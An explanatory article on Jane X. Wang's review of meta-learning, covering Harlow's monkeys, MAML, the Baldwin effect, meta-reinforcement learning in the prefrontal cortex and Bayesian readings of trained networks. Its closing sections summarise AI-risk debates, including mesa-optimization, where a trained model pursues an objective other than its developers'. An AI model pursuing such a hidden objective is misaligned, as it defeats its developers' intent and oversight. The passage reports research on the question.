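# Jane X. Wang's review "Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence" (2021)

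## The review and what it means by meta-learning

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, occurs when experience with many related tasks makes the next one faster to learn. Psychologists described it in animals and people long before computer scientists built it into neural networks. In the short review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) set out to give a single description of both bodies of work. Its only author, Jane X. Wang of the AI company DeepMind, posted it to the preprint server arXiv in November 2020, and the journal *Current Opinion in Behavioral Sciences* published it in 2021 (volume 38, pages 90–95).

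Wang earned a doctorate in applied physics at the University of Michigan and then did research in cognitive neuroscience at Northwestern University, according to CogX's short biography, *Jane Wang*. In *Can Meta-Learning Unlock the Magic of AI?*, an interview with the investment firm LDV Capital, she discussed her early research on human memory and recalled applying to DeepMind before it had published its first paper.

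Wang's stated aim is to recast older research on biological intelligence in the terms that machine-learning researchers now use. She classifies findings about monkeys, infants and brain circuits as cases of one arrangement, in which slow learning supplies whatever makes faster learning possible. She reports no new experiments. Her motive is partly practical. Deep learning systems, which are neural networks of many layers trained on examples, need far more data than a person does, and a learner that starts a task with suitable assumptions can manage with less.

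Thomas (2019), in *Learning to learn*, traces the idea of meta-learning to the 1890s, when psychologists wrote of "transfer of training". In 1942 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson described a subject who goes through a series of similar learning experiments and learns a little faster in each. He had only two hypothetical graphs to illustrate this, but Harry Harlow's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin produced data seven years later.

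### Harlow's monkeys

Harlow put two objects that looked different in front of a monkey. One covered a small well with a morsel of food in it, the other an empty well. The monkey chose one and kept the food if there was any. The experimenter then hid the tray, shuffled the objects between left and right at random, and let the monkey choose again. The same object covered the food every time, wherever it stood. In Wang's account this went on for six trials, after which two new objects replaced the old pair and the monkey had to start over. (Six trials became the common practice only gradually, as Thomas notes; the number varied in the earlier work.)

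The monkey can't tell which of two new objects hides the food, so its first choice is a guess. After that, it can choose correctly every time by staying with the first object if it had food under it and switching to the other if it didn't. Psychologists call this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift". A learner that follows it gets the first trial right half the time and the other five always, for an average of 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 correct choices out of 6, or about 92%. A learner that guesses throughout averages 3. No learner can average more than 5.5, because the first choice is always a guess.

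Harlow's monkeys came fairly close to that ceiling, but it took them a long time. Medin (1972) reports in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* that they worked through 344 problems, each with its own pair of objects. On the first 8 problems, they chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and they improved gradually to more than 90% on the last 112. A monkey that stayed at 90% from the second trial to the sixth would collect, on average, 0.5 + 5 × 0.9 = 5 morsels out of 6.

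The monkeys had become better at learning this kind of problem. Medin dismisses two less interesting explanations. The monkeys had not found a feature common to all the rewarded objects, since a feature that went with food in one problem might go with the empty well in the next. They also were not just getting used to the apparatus, because monkeys in such experiments have usually had a lot of practice pushing objects aside for food before the first problem.

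### Two loops, and what passes between them

In Harlow's experiment, the monkey learns at two very different speeds. Within one pair of objects, it learns which object hides the food. Machine-learning researchers call this fast process the inner loop. Over hundreds of pairs, it also learns a method for finding the food, and this slow process is the outer loop. Each pair of objects is a task, and the task distribution is the family of problems from which the tasks come. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), a paper on artificial networks, describes the same division in general terms, with a lower-level system that adapts quickly to each new task and a slower system that tunes it across tasks. Harlow measured only the monkeys' choices, so the loops describe behaviour, and the percentages alone cannot show whether the brain has a separate mechanism for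 each loop.

The monkey learns which action to take from reward and its absence, which researchers call reinforcement learning (RL). Many RL methods and many theories of the brain are based on the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. A monkey with no idea which object covers the food expects half a morsel on average. Finding food produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and finding an empty well produces 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A practised monkey on its second trial expects a whole morsel and gets one, so the error is zero. Neuroscientists attribute this signal to dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to influence each other.

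The outer loop gives the inner loop an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has seen the data. In probabilistic terms, an inductive bias is a prior. Suppose an inexperienced monkey considers it equally likely that food goes with object A, object B, the left side or the right side. It chooses A, which is on the left, and finds food. Two hypotheses remain, "object A" and "left side", each with probability one half. If A is on the right in the next trial, the monkey has to guess again. A practised monkey has learned to ignore the sides, so it starts with probability one half on each object, and finding food once is enough to identify the rewarded object.

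Real monkeys may not do this calculation, but they do make the error that the example predicts. Medin describes extra mistakes on the trial where the correct object first changes sides, as expected if the animal is still unsure whether the object or its position brought the reward. Harlow reported in 1950 that these mistakes became rarer as trials went on. In a later experiment, their number also fell, but not relative to mistakes on comparable trials where the object stayed on the same side.

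An inductive bias helps only where it fits the environment. In the interview with LDV Capital, Wang called it an assumption that the environment is a certain way, and compared it to a stereotype, which allows quick decisions but can also mislead. Experiments with rats show how much performance depends on the match between learner and task. Thomas (2012), in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, reports that rats given visual problems were only about 55% correct on the second trial after 1,000 problems, while chimpanzees reached 90% or more in about 200. Rats see poorly, and when Bailey and Thomas gave them problems based on smell, they averaged 76% on the second trial over just 60 problems.

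The range of tasks also matters. Medin describes monkeys that had 2,000 trials of practice on only six pairs of objects, then did about as well on a standard series of new pairs as monkeys with no practice. In another study, monkeys trained only on new problems later did better than monkeys for which seven of every ten training problems were repeats. A learner that keeps seeing the same few tasks can memorize the answers, which don't help with new tasks.

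One result seems to contradict this. Five monkeys trained on just four objects, in every pairing, and then performed excellently on new objects straight away. But an object rewarded in one problem was often unrewarded in another, so memorizing would have failed and the monkeys had to use the outcome of the first trial. That is probably why so few objects were enough, although varying the rewards is not enough on its own. In the study with repeated problems, one group had its rewards reassigned at random and still fell behind the monkeys that saw only new objects.

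Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether the monkeys learned a rule. Thomas thinks an animal could succeed without one by choosing object A, finding food, associating A with food, and continuing to choose A. On this view, practice has made the animal efficient at forming and holding simple associations, and "win-stay, lose-shift" is the experimenter's description of the result. Medin also argued that the improvement need not involve any complex abstraction. He preferred an account in which feedback from expected rewards generalizes from one problem to the next. Wang writes of monkeys learning an abstract rule, which credits them with more, but her larger argument does not depend on it. Meta-learning requires only that earlier tasks speed up learning on later ones, and Harlow's monkeys met that requirement whichever account of the mechanism is right.

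### How machines learn to learn

An artificial neural network computes its output from its input through many adjustable connection strengths, called weights. Ordinary training nudges the weights, example after example, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Meta-learning puts a second process around this one, and Wang names four things that researchers have had it learn. The first is the set of weights from which training on a new task starts. The second is the update rule, the procedure that turns errors into changes of weights. The third is a representation of the inputs in which a new item is easy to classify by comparing it with a few labelled ones. The fourth is the inner learning procedure itself, which researchers don't specify. It arises inside a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next and so gives it a memory.

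Learned starting weights are the easiest to follow in symbols. The best-known method is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML. In the notation of *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the network starts every task with weights θ and takes one step of ordinary training on task t:

φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ)

Here L_t is the error on the task, the gradient ∇L_t(θ) gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. That step is the inner loop. The outer loop adjusts θ to make the error after the step, L_t(φ_t), small across all the tasks, regardless of how well θ performs before the step.

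For example, suppose a network has a single weight and faces two tasks, whose ideal weights are 1 and 3. If the error is half the squared distance from the ideal and α is 0.5, one training step covers half the distance to the target. Starting from 0, the network reaches 0.5 on the first task and 1.5 on the second, and the errors add up to 0.125 + 1.125 = 1.25. Starting from 2, it reaches 1.5 and 2.5, and the errors add up to 0.25. The best starting weight is 2, halfway between the two ideals, although it is ideal for neither task. It acts as a prior, a best guess made before any data arrive, and Wang cites a proof that for MAML the correspondence with Bayesian inference is exact.

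The recurrent network is the closest to Harlow's monkeys, and Wang studies it in her own research. Training across many tasks, the outer loop, sets the network's weights. Researchers can then freeze the weights, and the network still improves within a new task because its changing activity retains information about what has happened so far. In 2018 Wang and others proposed a model of the brain's prefrontal cortex based on this kind of network.

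Learning how to learn takes longer than learning to solve one problem, as Wang told LDV Capital. Harlow's monkeys needed hundreds of problems before they could solve the next in a single trial. The extra time is worthwhile when many more tasks of the same kind lie ahead.

Wang said in the interview that the concept applies to any learning process with parameters that can themselves be learned, not only to neural networks. This broad definition lets her cover evolution, classroom learning and MAML in one paper, but it has drawn criticism. *Learning salon* (tkukurin, 2021), a viewer's notes on a public discussion with Wang, records one participant's remark that machine learning has a clear mathematical notion of meta-learning while psychology and neuroscience use a looser one. Another participant argued that much of what looks like meta-learning is only the retrieval of earlier experience.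 Harlow's design partly answers this objection, because a monkey cannot retrieve the answer to a problem whose objects it has never seen. It could still retrieve a strategy, though, and that is hard to distinguish from learning to learn. According to the same notes, Wang conceded that there is no good theory of how related two tasks are, which leaves a gap in the definition because it relies on tasks being related.

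### Three timescales and three strands of neuroscience

Harlow's monkeys could already see objects and reach for them, and they already wanted food. Wang's diagram of nested learning accounts for this by adding a level above the two loops. This top level is evolution, which works across generations and captures what hardly ever changes, such as the basic physics of objects and elementary movements. The middle level is learning within a lifetime, which picks up the general structure of a kind of task, such as how video games work or how to find one's way around a city. The bottom level is fast adaptation within one task, such as playing a new game or finding a certain restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each level supplies priors to the one below.

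"Outer" and "inner" are therefore relative terms. Lifetime learning is the inner loop relative to evolution and the outer loop relative to learning the new video game. The three scales are also a simplification. In the interview, Wang doubted that the scales are discrete, and she counted the pruning of connections in the growing brain as another scale between evolution and everyday experience.

Wang then sorts the neuroscience into three strands, according to what the slower process supplies. The first concerns meta-parameters, the settings of a learning process, such as how far a single surprise should shift an expectation. The second concerns representations: mental frameworks that make new facts easier to store and retrieve, and hierarchies in which a general rule governs more specific ones. The third concerns inferring latent states, which are facts about the current task that the learner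 cannot see. For example, a practised monkey infers from one trial which of two unfamiliar objects hides the food. Wang argues that in reinforcement learning, this kind of inference differs little from the fastest level of learning.

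## What evolution and lifetime experience contribute to fast learning

### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described an indirect way that learning can affect how a species evolves, even though animals don't inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, and Wang offers it as one of the most interesting examples of nested learning.

Turney's *How to Shift Bias* separates the effect into two parts. If an instinct is useful only when complete, an animal born with half of it gains nothing, so natural selection cannot build the instinct up gradually. But an animal that can learn the missing half benefits and leaves more offspring, which inherit both its ability to learn and its half of the instinct. At this stage, selection favours learning. However, learning takes time and energy, and the learner makes mistakes. If the environment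 stays the same for many generations, animals that have less to learn do better, and inborn behaviour gradually replaces the learned version without any animal's experience changing its genes.

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated an extreme case. Each organism had a small neural network with 20 possible connections and benefited only if all of them were set correctly. One gene controlled each connection. Type 1 genes fixed the connection correctly, type 0 genes fixed it wrongly, and type ? genes left the organism to guess the setting.

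Without the guessing, an organism would have to be born with all 20 connections right. If each gene is equally likely to be right or wrong, the chance of that is 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The simulation had only 50,000 births (1,000 organisms over 50 generations). An organism with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection did not favour organisms that were closer to the solution. Hinton and Nowlan compared the problem to finding a needle in a haystack.

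Learning makes the search easier because it rewards some of the near misses. Each organism had up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided switches. In Turney's statement of the rule, an organism that found the right settings after i guesses had a fitness, which determined its chance of becoming a parent, of

F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

An organism born with all 20 genes correct scored 20, and one that never succeeded scored 1. With five undecided genes and the rest correct, each guess has a 1 in 32 chance of success, so the organism needs 32 guesses on average and scores about 19.4. With ten undecided genes, the chance per guess falls to 1 in 1,024, and the organism has a 62% chance of succeeding within its 1,000 guesses. An organism with a single 0, however, can never succeed, even if its other 19 genes are correct.

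At the start, half of the genes were undecided and the rest were split evenly between right and wrong, so only about three organisms in 1,000 had no wrong genes. Their descendants soon took over. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) reports that the wrong genes disappeared after about 20 generations, leaving about 55% of genes right and 45% undecided. The undecided genes remained because an organism can set a few switches in a few guesses, so there is little selection pressure to fix them genetically.

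Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that such runs show only that selection favours learning. Demonstrating the whole effect requires the learned behaviour to become innate throughout the population. They reran the simulation until all the organisms were genetically identical. The fully correct set of genes spread to the whole population in about 17% of runs with learning, compared with an estimated chance of roughly one in ten million without it. But when organisms had very many guesses, those with a few undecided genes did almost as well as those with none, and the correct set took over less often. For 20 genes, the best number of guesses was about 256.

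Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* that a population can sometimes evolve the correct combination of genes without learning. An organism with that combination becomes a parent so often that it leaves more than one equally good offspring on average. Hinton and Nowlan had wrongly thought that, without learning, mating would break up the combination whenever it arose. When Santos and colleagues started with half the genes right and half wrong, populations without learning reached the correct set in 14 of 100 runs. The benefit of learning therefore depends heavily on the starting mix. They also saw no clear evidence that the Baldwin effect occurs in nature.

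These criticisms hardly affect Wang's argument, since she cites the simulation to show that evolution can select for faster learning, which Fontanari and Santos accept. A bigger limitation for her purposes is that the simulation has a single task whose answer never changes, while meta-learning concerns families of tasks with different answers.

### Evolving a good starting point

Evolution can also select for fast learning across a family of related tasks. In a footnote, Wang mentions a proposed link between the Baldwin effect and MAML, the method that learns starting weights. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), Fernando, Sygnowski, Wang and colleagues evolved a population of neural networks to fit sine curves. Each network got ten points from a curve of unknown height and position, took five steps of ordinary training, and then had to predict other points on the same curve.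 A network that couldn't learn could at best reproduce the average curve. Networks whose inherited weights let them adapt quickly did better and had more offspring. The offspring inherited their parents' starting weights with small random changes, but nothing their parents had learned.

MAML works in much the same way but has a different outer loop, which uses gradients to calculate how to improve the starting weights, whereas evolution tries random changes and keeps the ones that work. Fernando and colleagues found the two methods comparable on the sine curves, though MAML needed less data in simple cases. But evolution can also tune settings that have no gradient, such as a choice between separate options.

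Wang's biological examples follow the same pattern, in which animals inherit a capacity and learn the content. Place cells are neurons that tend to fire only when an animal is in a particular spot. The tendency to form them is innate, but the animal has to learn a new map for each environment. Wang presumes that this arrangement evolved because animals benefit from working out quickly where they are. Organizing knowledge spatially also seems to help people learn non-spatial concepts.

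The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that human infants have core knowledge from very early in life, including ideas of objects and agents, and that all other understanding builds on it. An infant who already expects objects to persist has less to work out from what it sees. Innate knowledge can also appear after birth, on a schedule. In Alison Gopnik's account, children form increasingly complex theories about the world, and new ways of testing them, in a fairly predictable order. Wang takes how little these patterns vary as a sign of their value. That inference is plausible, but the consistency of the patterns is weaker evidence than a simulation that compares populations with and without a trait.

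### When it is better not to learn

The outer loop does not always produce a learner. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, asked when a fixed, innate behaviour does better than learning. Their simplest case amounts to a choice between two levers. One always gives a reward of 0. The other gives −1 on average across lifetimes, but its average reward differs from one lifetime to the next, and single pulls vary around that lifetime's average. The agent can stay with the safe lever all its life, or it can use some pulls to find out whether the risky lever is better in its lifetime.

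Suppose that one pull reveals the risky lever's payoff exactly. If the payoff has a standard deviation of 1 across lifetimes, it is positive in 16% of them. The first pull loses 1 on average. An agent that keeps pulling the lever only when the payoff is positive then gains 0.083 per later pull, averaged over all lifetimes. These gains make up for the initial loss only if more than 12 pulls remain. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the risky lever is better in 2% of lifetimes, and the agent needs about 236 further pulls to break even. If single pulls are noisy, the agent needs several to judge the lever, so it loses more while learning.

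Innate behaviour is better than adapting when tasks differ so little that the same choice is nearly always best. It is also better when adapting would help a great deal but take too long. For example, *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* attributes a gazelle's ability to run shortly after birth to its not having months to learn.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on many versions of the lever task. The networks learned to explore or to play safe in about the conditions where each is mathematically optimal. Near the boundary between the two, the researchers trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points, and some learned to explore while others never tried the risky lever. In a small maze, networks trained with short lifetimes went straight to a small reward in a fixed place, while networks with longer lifetimes searched for bigger rewards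 whose location changed. Networks performed worse when their lifetime differed in length from the one they were trained for. In Wang's terms, the slow level of learning may supply a habit instead of a faster way to learn, depending on how much time the fast level has.

### Objections to evolution as an outer loop

People debating AI risk often use evolution as a model of AI training. Evolution slowly produced human brains that learn much faster than it does, and some writers expect training to produce AI systems whose abilities improve rapidly in the same way. Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes both reject the comparison, for different reasons.

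In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) points out that an animal learns throughout its life, but its descendants inherit only its genes. Pope conservatively estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Human abilities jumped when culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. AI developers don't let a model learn for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small adjustment to its successor, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump in AI abilities (the "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump of this sort).

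In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that people, not an automated search, will design the learning algorithm of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the analogy he prefers, the genome corresponds to program code, lifetime learning to the training run, and evolution to the engineers. Byrnes regards most meta-learning research as adjusting a few settings in algorithms that people have designed. That description fits learned learning rates and, more loosely, MAML, but not the recurrent networks that Wang studies, because nobody writes their inner learning procedure.

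Neither argument undermines Wang's claim that slow learning makes fast learning more efficient. Evolution loses what each animal learned but keeps the genes that helped it learn, and MAML likewise discards the adapted weights after each task. In this respect, evolution is more like meta-learning than like the ordinary training of a large model. Pope's argument limits what anyone can infer from evolution about the future of AI, which Wang does not try to forecast.

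The three levels in Wang's diagram leave out culture, which carries knowledge from one lifetime to the next without changing genes. Engineers can transfer knowledge between computers even more directly, by copying what one machine has learned to another.

Pope also cites a later study of MAML that achieved about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's computation. If that holds generally, MAML's outer loop mostly supplies useful representations that need little adjustment, and it contributes less to fast learning than MAML's name suggests.

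The comparison is more useful to researchers who want to explain animal behaviour. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich et al., 2026) recommends nested loops for simulating how evolution and individual development produce lasting differences in behaviour. These simulations are more realistic if learned knowledge is lost at death.

### Learning how fast to learn

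Within a lifetime, experience can change the settings of the learning process itself. In a simple model of learning from reward, an animal keeps an estimate V of what an option pays and updates it after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is a meta-parameter that determines how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

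Suppose an option has been paying 1 on 80% of trials, so that V = 0.8, and then pays nothing three times in a row. A slow learner with α = 0.1 lowers its estimate to 0.72, 0.65 and 0.58, while a fast learner with α = 0.4 lowers it to 0.48, 0.29 and 0.17. The slow learner is more accurate if the three failures were bad luck, but less accurate if the option has stopped paying. If the payoff rate stayed at 80% for a long time, the slow learner's estimate would typically be off by about 0.09 and the fast learner's by 0.20. After a lasting change, though, the slow learner needs seven trials to move halfway to the new value, while the fast learner needs two. An animal therefore does best to raise α when payoffs change often and lower it when they are steady.

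In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues found that people learned faster when payoffs were volatile than when they were stable. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, tracked the volatility. Wang describes this activity as driving the changes in learning rate, but the correlation alone does not establish that. The study also does not show where this ability comes from. People may learn from experience to revise their expectations quickly in unstable situations, or they may have evolved a mechanism that responds to volatility without such learning.

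In 2002, Kenji Doya suggested that the brain might control such settings through neuromodulators, chemicals that influence large numbers of neurons at once. In his proposal, dopamine carries the reward prediction error and acetylcholine sets the learning rate. Serotonin determines how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones, and noradrenaline determines how often the animal tries an option other than the one that looks best.

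Other work that Wang cites links the anterior cingulate to balancing exploration against the use of what the animal already knows. The same region and parts of the prefrontal cortex may also control whether the animal repeats actions that were rewarded in the past or plans ahead with a model of the environment. If so, the brain adjusts which learning system it relies on as well as how fast each one learns. Machine-learning researchers let programs learn meta-parameters because this improves performance and avoids tuning them by hand.

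### Schemas, rules and a bias toward structure

Even with the best learning rate, an animal learns slowly if it has to treat every situation as new. A schema, or organized framework of knowledge, lets it apply what it already knows. For example, someone who knows how airports work can find the gate in an unfamiliar one because check-in, security and boarding come in the usual order. Wang cites researchers who attribute the effect of schemas on memory to interactions between the cortex and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, as those memories stabilize.

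Hierarchical rules also reduce how much has to be learned. A pedestrian should look right first when crossing a street in London and left first in Paris. The general rule about which side traffic drives on governs many specific ones, so a visitor to another country where people drive on the left can apply the London habits at once. According to research that Wang finds particularly compelling, the prefrontal cortex is organized in a similar hierarchy, with more abstract levels of control towards the front. She thinks this suggests nested learning, but a brain could have a hierarchy of rules without a hierarchy of learning processes.

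The ability to find such structure appears early. Eight-month-old infants learn hierarchical rules and pick up statistical regularities in speech. Adults look for structure even when a task doesn't require it. This takes some effort and brings no immediate gain, but it can help later, because a person who has learned two separate sets of rules and recognizes which one applies in a new setting doesn't have to relearn each response.

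Experience may be enough to produce hierarchical control. Wang cites computational work in which networks with no built-in hierarchy developed such control after training on tasks for which the best strategy is hierarchical. Studies of animals and people seldom follow this process from the beginning. Wang complains that research on schemas generally examines how an existing schema affects new learning, not how the schema was learned. Such experiments can measure how much a schema speeds up the inner loop, but they start after the outer loop has produced it.

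## Learning algorithms that are themselves learned

In computer models, unlike in most studies of schemas, researchers can follow the outer loop from its first step. The most important model in Wang's review is a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning on a long series of related tasks.

### Learning with frozen weights

In their 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues trained networks on two-armed bandits. In a two-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise gives nothing. The player doesn't know the probabilities, so it has to use some of its choices to find out which arm is better before settling on it. Each network played 20,000 bandits of 100 trials. For every new bandit, the researchers drew both probabilities at random and reset the network's activity. On each trial, the network's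 only inputs were its last choice, the reward that followed and the trial number.

The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 new bandits. The networks still tried both arms and shifted towards the better one, relying on their activity alone. Networks that received no reward input performed at chance.

The usual measure of success is regret, the expected reward lost by choosing the worse arm. If the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 75% and 25%, each wrong choice loses 0.5 on average, and a player who chooses at random for 100 trials loses about 25. The trained networks had less regret than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index strategy, the optimal benchmark. These results are averages for the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical network would have done worse.

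The learned procedure is also adapted to the tasks it was trained on. In a second family of bandits, the payoff probabilities of the two arms always added up to 1. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand and the left arm fails once, its expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The right arm's expected payoff stays at 1/2 if the arms are independent, but rises to 2/3 if they are linked. General-purpose algorithms ignore this link, while networks trained on linked arms found the better arm sooner.

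### Dopamine as the trainer of the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, with five co-authors, turned this into a theory of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). In the standard account, dopamine's error signal gradually strengthens the connections that lead to rewarded actions. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent choices and rewards and update the value of each option, so the brain seems to have two reinforcement learning systems. The paper proposes that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal one.

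In this theory, the recurrent network corresponds to the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus (deeper brain structures) that connect to it. In the outer loop, dopamine slowly adjusts the network's connections over many related tasks. The prefrontal network learns each new task in the inner loop, through changes in its activity.

One simulation used the task from Behrens's study, in which people learned faster when payoffs were volatile. The network had trained on 40,000 episodes with varying volatility. With its weights frozen, it also learned faster in volatile periods, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility. This suggests that experience can produce this adjustment in learning speed without a dedicated mechanism.

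The outer learning rate in this simulation was 0.00005, and the inner rates were orders of magnitude larger. The comparison is loose, because the outer rate scales changes to connection weights, while the inner rate describes how far an estimated payoff moves after each result. The researchers estimated the inner rates by fitting a simple learning rule to the network's choices, so the network need not contain a single quantity corresponding to α.

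The theory also explains a puzzling dopamine response in monkeys. In an experiment, only one of two targets gave juice, and occasionally the targets swapped. After a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before it had tried that target again. A system that only strengthened rewarded associations would have to try the second target before its response to it could change. The network's simulated prediction errors showed the same pattern as the monkeys' dopamine, because the network had learned that the targets always swap together and the errors depend on its expectations.

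Another simulation used the "two-step" task, which researchers designed to detect planning. Each of two actions leads to its own second stage with probability 0.8, and otherwise to the other action's stage. One stage gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these odds occasionally swap. If the first action happens to lead to the second action's usual stage and a reward follows, a learner that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose the first action again, but one that uses the task's structure will switch to the second. The network switched, even though the RL method that trained it was the kind that simply repeats rewarded actions.

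The network's input can also include the prediction error. When Wang and colleagues raised or lowered that input, the frozen network's preferences changed much as those of rats did when their dopamine was manipulated. On this reading, dopamine both trains the network and supplies it with information about recent rewards.

Finally, the researchers trained networks on a version of Harlow's task that used pairs of photographs on a simulated screen instead of objects. Only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance. Those 14 chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with photographs they had never seen. But after first beating chance, they typically needed thousands more episodes to reach their best performance, whereas Harlow's monkeys worked through only 344 problems. The networks also had to learn to process images and keep facing the screen, which monkeys can already do. The published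 learning curve covers only the successful networks, so it doesn't show how reliably this kind of training works.

All of these simulations were designed to reproduce general patterns, not to fit the data closely, and most treated the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. They show that the proposed mechanism could explain the findings, but other mechanisms might also explain them.

### Why training favours Bayesian inference

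Wang's review states that, with enough training, the activity of such networks comes close to optimal Bayesian updating. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), which Wang co-authored, explains why with an example. A biologist discovers a new insect species, measures three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and has to predict the length of the next one.

Suppose that average lengths across species follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The three specimens average 14.3 cm, but the prior suggests that such a long species is unusual. Bayesian inference weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 1/3² = 0.11 and the three measurements together have 3/2² = 0.75,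 so the measurements get 87% of the weight:

0.87 × 14.3 + 0.13 × 10 ≈ 13.8 cm

The prediction for the next insect has a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm. Most of this is variation among individuals, and the rest is uncertainty about the species' average.

A recurrent network can learn to make this prediction without anyone giving it the formula. In training, it sees a few lengths from one species, predicts the next, and moves on to another species. Its score is the average of

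log q(next length | lengths so far)

where q is the probability density that the network assigned to the length that actually came next. The network gives the same prediction whenever it sees 16, 12 and 15, whichever species they came from. Its best prediction is therefore the actual distribution of next lengths across all the species that produce those three measurements, and this is exactly what Bayesian inference calculates.

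For example, about 70% of those next insects are longer than 12.6 cm. A forecast of 70% gets an average log score of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 50% and −0.76 for 90%. Forecasts that are too cautious or too confident score worse, so training pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer.

The network needs only examples, which helps when nobody can write down the prior or when the exact calculation is too difficult. But the argument describes the best possible predictor, and a real network matches it only if the network is flexible enough to represent the solution and training finds that solution. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that it will. The new tasks must also resemble the training tasks, since a network trained on insects has no suitable prior for whales.

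Binz and colleagues describe a network with only one hidden unit that reproduced several human biases, including a tendency to neglect base rates. A learner with limited capacity can thus make systematic errors even though its training rewards correct inference.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks whose optimal solutions can be calculated. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

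The researchers also compared what happens inside the two kinds of agent. To predict a biased coin's next toss, a Bayesian agent needs to know only how many heads and tails have come up. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, two heads in three tosses give a 3/5 chance of heads next, whatever the order. The researchers could recover the Bayesian agent's state and nearly the same predictions from a trained network's activity. The reverse did not always work, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details such as the order of the tosses.

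Recovering the counts is weak evidence on its own, because they were often present in the activity of untrained networks too, which can preserve their inputs without using them sensibly. The match in predictions is more convincing, but Mikulik and colleagues had to choose simple tasks to know the right answers, and they caution that training may not reach the optimum on harder ones.

### Learning a task or recognizing it

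A coin's bias and a species' average length are both latent states. In the insect example, inferring the latent state is the same as learning about the species. Wang makes this point more generally when she claims that there is "little distinction" between the two in RL, which lets her count neuroscience research on latent states as research on meta-learning. For example, she cites a proposal that the prefrontal cortex tests hypotheses about which of several stored strategies fits the current situation.

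Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested a similar idea. They trained one agent that kept its memory throughout a task. A second agent lost its memory after each attempt, but was told which task it faced from the second attempt on. In the simplest case, one of two arms always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly, for an average total reward of 9.5 over ten pulls. The two agents also did equally well in a corridor where the goal could be at either end.

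The second agent could not learn from one attempt to the next, so its success shows that knowing the task is enough to perform well here. Alver and Precup conclude that the first agent's activity serves as a belief about which task it is in. That is plausible, but the experiment compares performance and does not examine the activity. There were also only two possible tasks, so the agent had little to remember besides which one it was in.

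This view explains some failures. For example, a simulated ant robot trained only to run forwards could not adapt to running backwards. If the inner loop works by identifying which familiar task it faces, it has no correct option when the task is unfamiliar.

The inner loop is still an algorithm, because it is a fixed procedure that turns each new observation into an updated state and a choice. But inner loops that fit this description can differ widely in how much they can do. The one for Alver and Precup's two arms only has to remember which arm gives the reward, while one for arbitrary payoffs has to combine many noisy results and decide when to stop exploring. The outer loop has produced a learning algorithm in both cases, but neither algorithm necessarily works outside its own family of tasks.

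### The dispute over learned inner optimizers

People who worry about AI risk care whether the inner loop counts as an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. The concern is that such a model could pursue a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Wang's review does not discuss this.

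In a 2020 online discussion, Adam Scholl described the 2018 model as an example of learning algorithms emerging spontaneously. Botvinick had said in an interview that his group had not set out to build a system that learns to learn. Scholl found the result alarming and took it as tentative evidence that training tends to produce inner optimizers.

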